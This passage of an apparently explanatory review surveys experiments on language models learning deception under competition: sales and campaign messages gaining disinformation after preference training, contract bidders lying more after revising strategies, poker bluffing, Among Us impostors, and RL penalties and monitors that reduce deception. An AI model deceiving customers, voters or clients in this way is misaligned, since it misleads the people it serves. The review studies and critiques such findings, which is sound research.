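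General-purpose language models can now play the full game too. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets them play without special training. It found that larger models played best, though a model with 24 billion parameters could finish games reliably. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) ran each of its set-ups with and without negotiation, using models such as GPT-4o and o1, which newer models have since overtaken. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared models' tactics with people's and examined which tactics were associated with success.

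None of these models needed to train on Diplomacy. A closer test of competition would train agents' language through play. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents trained this way. It hypothesises, among other things, that as training goes on, agents increasingly use "us vs them" rhetoric to build coalitions, explicitly offer to exchange favours and analyse their opponents' incentives. An agent could do all of this without saying anything false, so researchers would also need to compare its promises with its orders before and after training.

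## Language models tuned to win

Two recent experiments counted language models' misleading claims before and after the models adapted to competing for customers, voters or contracts. One experiment changed the models' weights through training, while the other kept the weights fixed and had each model rewrite its own instructions.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social-media posts about news articles. For each message, they gave the model a real product description, biography or article and instructed it to stay faithful to that source. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two small models that are free to download.

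For each source text, the model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, then chose which product they would buy, which candidate they would vote for or which post they would "like". Each reader had a short character sketch, such as one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou fine-tuned the model only on the message that most readers preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict each reader's thoughts on both messages.

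After one pass of training on 1,024 source texts, the models wrote messages for 1,024 new texts, and GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harm. GPT-4o counted a message as disinformation if it contained a number that was not in the source. For an article that reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, a trained model wrote that 80 people had died. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

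| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The largest relative increase was 188.6%, for disinformation in Qwen's posts, which went from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training, even though readers preferred the new posts to the old ones.

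The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was by mixing results from different models and training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales figure comes from training on winning messages alone and the deception figure from training with text feedback. Training on winning messages alone raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. Llama's own increases were 26.2% and 8.5%. Only the social-media figures come from the same model and method. The sales increase is also modest, since the trained Llama won 56.3% of head-to-head choices against its untrained self, where an equal match would give 50%.

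It is harder to tell whether the false claims won readers over. When Qwen trained on winning sales pitches alone, its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, yet it won only 50.08% of choices. Llama's posts became more popular and contained fewer invented numbers. El and Zou report a strong correlation between gains and harms in eight of ten cases, but each case compares only the original model and two trained versions.

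A second version of the experiment used readers described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models' gains were mostly larger with this audience, and harmful behavior increased less. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but on average disinformation in campaign statements did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

People also preferred the trained model's writing. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. The trained version won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. El and Zou ran this test only for sales, and they did not check whether people were choosing the descriptions with false claims in them. Their significance test treated all 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging the same products, so the result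 is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests.

This was training on relative reward, since a message counted as good only if it beat another. But El and Zou did not train a comparison model on absolute ratings, or on messages picked at random, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of competition from that of fine-tuning. There was also no arms race, because each message competed with another from the same model and the readers never learned. The readers also could not check a claim against the source. Real customers sometimes do, and El and Zou suggest that training on feedback from real people might therefore reduce the harm.

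### Bidders that rewrite their instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, two bidders compete for a contract. Each has a private profile listing its true skills, costs and limits. Neither fits the job perfectly, so an honest bidder has to admit a weakness or avoid the subject. For example, one client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and a senior one could finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

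The client, played by GPT-4o, sees what the bidders say but not their profiles. A second copy of GPT-4o sees the profiles and counts the false claims. After a contest, one bidder learns whether it won, reflects on what happened and rewrites its strategy for the next contest. As in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, the written strategy changes while the model stays the same.

With no mention of deception in their instructions, all six models won more often after this revision, and all six deceived in more of their turns:

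| Model | Contests won | Deceptive turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |

The bidders already lied often, and revising their strategies made them lie more. GPT-5 told at least one lie in 94% of contests before the revision and in 98% afterwards. But the increase in lying doesn't explain the increase in wins very well. After revising its strategy, Grok deceived in 48% of its turns and won 40% of its contests, while GPT-5 had deceived in 64% of its turns and won 6% before revising. DeepSeek had the smallest rise in win rate despite the largest rise in deception. The bidders may have learned something else from the first contest that helped them win, such as how to answer the client's main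 concern.

The starting figures are odd. The client had to choose one of the two bidders, so bidders should win half the time on average, and GPT-5's 48% is about what an evenly matched bidder should win. Yet before revision no model won more than 10% of contests in either bidder's role, and the paper does not explain this. The starting figures also match those for contests in which each bidder speaks only once. In such contests, the share of deceptive turns should equal the share of contests with a lie, but for GPT-5 the two are 64% and 94%.

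The researchers also tried steering the revision. They told some bidders to win at all costs, and others not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation. These tests used three models and ten scenarios, and the bidders had permission to deceive. Kimi won 90% of contests when advised to deceive, while Gemini won all of its contests when advised to be honest.

When the researchers applied the strategies to nine new scenarios, Gemini and Qwen won every contest using deceptive strategies. Qwen won about six of the nine (67%) using an honesty-guided strategy, while unrevised bidders won one or two. These figures support the paper's conclusion that deception transfers better, but the honesty-guided strategy also transferred.

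The honesty-guided bidders still deceived in about 40% of their turns. Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per contest with this guidance, compared with fewer than four after unguided revision. The paper interprets the higher count as showing that honesty needs more rhetorical effort, but it defines the count as a measure of false claims.

### Is deception evolutionarily stable?

*Evolving Deception* goes further and calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. In evolutionary game theory, this means that once almost everyone in a population uses the strategy, a few newcomers using a different one cannot spread. Let *W*(*X*, *Y*) be the chance that a bidder using strategy *X* beats a bidder using *Y*. Deception (*D*) is stable against honesty (*H*) if

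*W*(*D*, *D*) > *W*(*H*, *D*).

The full definition adds a rule for ties, which makes no difference here. Two bidders with the same strategy each win half the time, so *W*(*D*, *D*) is 1/2. Deception is therefore stable only if honest bidders win less than half of their contests against deceivers.

The experiment did not measure whether competition selects for deception, because it had no population of bidders. One bidder revised its strategy once, against an opponent that did not revise, so it did not show how revised deceivers fare against each other or against revised honest bidders. Honesty-guided bidders often beat opponents that were allowed to lie, which if anything is evidence against selection for deception, but they were too dishonest themselves for their wins to settle the question.

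Stability would also depend on the client, which here could not check a claim, remember a bidder or refuse to pay for late work. Giving it any of these abilities would change *W*, and might make honesty the better strategy.

### Does winning take theory of mind?

A bidder could win by working out what a particular client believes, or just by promising every client more. Researchers can look for a similar difference in poker, where a player can bluff at random or bluff opponents it expects to fold.

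In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play 100 hands of Texas Hold'em against one another. In some sessions the agents could keep notes between hands, and in some they received advice on poker strategy. Lin and Hou ran five sessions of each of the four combinations, with or without notes and with or without advice.

Only agents with memory produced models of their opponents. They began with labels such as "aggressive player", then made predictions, and sometimes considered what an opponent thought of them. One agent noted that an opponent called Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn", the second-to-last round of betting. Later, with a weak hand of a nine and a six, it raised in three consecutive rounds and made Doyle fold. Bluffs based on an opponent model appeared in 18.2% of hands when agents had both memory and advice, in 11.6% with memory alone,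 and in none without memory. Simpler bluffs appeared in 14% to 25% of hands across all four conditions. This is consistent with Kuhn's poker, where bluffing is useful even without a model of the opponent.

The contrast between the conditions is partly a result of the method. Lin and Hou graded opponent models by reading the agents' notes, but they had forbidden the agents without memory to write any. Those agents might have reasoned about their opponents during a hand without leaving a record. In the notes that were written, 55.4% of the labels pointed in the right direction, which is not clearly better than guessing. All three players at a table had the same abilities, so the sessions could not show whether an agent with memory beats one without it. The study examined what a model can do with a record of past hands. No weights changed during play, so it did not test the effects of competitive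 training.

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested more directly whether good play requires a good model of the opponent. They used a two-choice version of hide-and-seek in which the seeker won a point by matching the hider's choice and lost one otherwise, while the hider won by choosing differently. The opponents were simple programs, so the researchers knew exactly what each one believed and how likely it was to make each choice.

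They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on recorded games labelled with the move to make. Against an opponent that models how others learn, its average score as seeker over 50 rounds rose from −13.5 to +2.3. As hider it still lost on average, but by 1.2 points instead of 14.4. A version trained to state its predictions as well as its moves also improved in both roles. But in six recorded matches, its predictions were less accurate than always guessing 50%. Their average squared error against the opponents' true probabilities was 0.131, compared with 0.052 for the constant guess and 0.168 for the untrained model.

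This is possible because a player only has to predict which side is more likely. If the opponent has a 55% chance of going left, a seeker who estimates 51% and one who estimates 99% both go left and score the same. A player can also do well by spotting a habit. One model trained by reinforcement learning averaged more than 33 points out of 50 in both roles against a program that repeats winning moves and switches after losing ones, but against GPT-5.4 it lost 8.6 points as seeker and 17.5 as hider.

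GPT-5.4 had trouble inferring beliefs too. It chose the best move in 36 of 54 decisions when it had to estimate the opponent's belief itself, and in 52 when the researchers told it the true belief. A model may be better at exploiting a belief than at inferring it, so a rising win rate is not enough to show that competition has improved its theory of mind.

### Lying without competitive training

Deception can also fail to help in a game designed around it. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors try to kill the crew before the crew votes them out. All the players were copies of Llama 3.2, a weak model by today's standards. Of the statements classed as deceptive, 91.2% were vague or evasive and only 2.2% were outright lies. Players were more evasive in games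 where the crew voted more people out, but no type of deception predicted who won. Impostors can win by killing quietly, so talk may matter less here than in a negotiation, where players can only talk.

Other models often fail to do what they announce, even without competitive training. In *When Agents Lie*, groups of five agents announced what they would do and then acted in each of ten rounds. The share of announcements they didn't follow ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick in another.

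Some of these broken announcements did no harm. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements in this game, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% and ordered the expensive dish. The two models would look about equally dishonest if judged only by how often they broke their announcements.

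The models changed in different directions over repeated rounds. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6% in the second, after seeing the results. In a game where one player must accept a loss for the group's benefit, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements at first and more than 30% by the fifth round.

None of these experiments trained a language model through self-play and then tested its honesty outside the game. El and Zou used new products, candidates and articles, but kept the same three tasks. The nine new scenarios in *Evolving Deception* were all bidding contests.

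### Penalising deception

Reward can also penalise deception. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, tried this with a model playing a seller who wants a buyer to view a house. Only the seller knows the truth about the house's five features, such as whether it has a garage.

Their measure, belief misalignment, is how far the conversation moves the buyer's beliefs from the truth. A language model estimates those beliefs. Suppose the house has no garage and the buyer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of one. If the conversation raises that to 90%, the belief has moved 0.4 further from the truth. The score is the sum of these changes over all five features, divided by the number of messages the seller sent. Because it is based on the buyer's beliefs rather than the seller's statements, the measure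 can detect a seller who misleads without saying anything false. It also matched people's ratings of deception better than four alternatives did.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the original Llama model scored 0.42, and the standard version tuned to follow instructions scored 0.49. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for belief misalignment lowered the score to 0.11. The paper's headline reduction of 77.6% compares this result with the instruction-tuned model. The researchers trained the original model, and compared with its score, the reduction is about 74%.

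The seller's task reward also fell, from 0.52 to 0.40. Greater honesty may not have caused the drop, because a version trained only to maximise task reward, using a different algorithm, also ended at 0.40. Ordinary fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations cut misalignment to 0.25 and left the reward at 0.52, so at least some of the original deception was not increasing the seller's reward.

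Abdulhai and colleagues also measured deception in the bargaining game over books, hats and balls that the 2017 negotiation bots had played, but they applied the penalty only to house sales. Their results show that noncompetitive training can also make a model more deceptive. Instruction tuning raised the larger Llama-3.1-70B's deception score from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house-selling task, though it lowered the score from 0.52 to 0.33 in a nutrition-advice task.

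The penalty works only if someone can supply the facts, which is easy for five features of an imaginary house and much harder for an open-ended job. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used competition instead. They trained agents against a monitor that was also learning to expose them, which sharply reduced deception.
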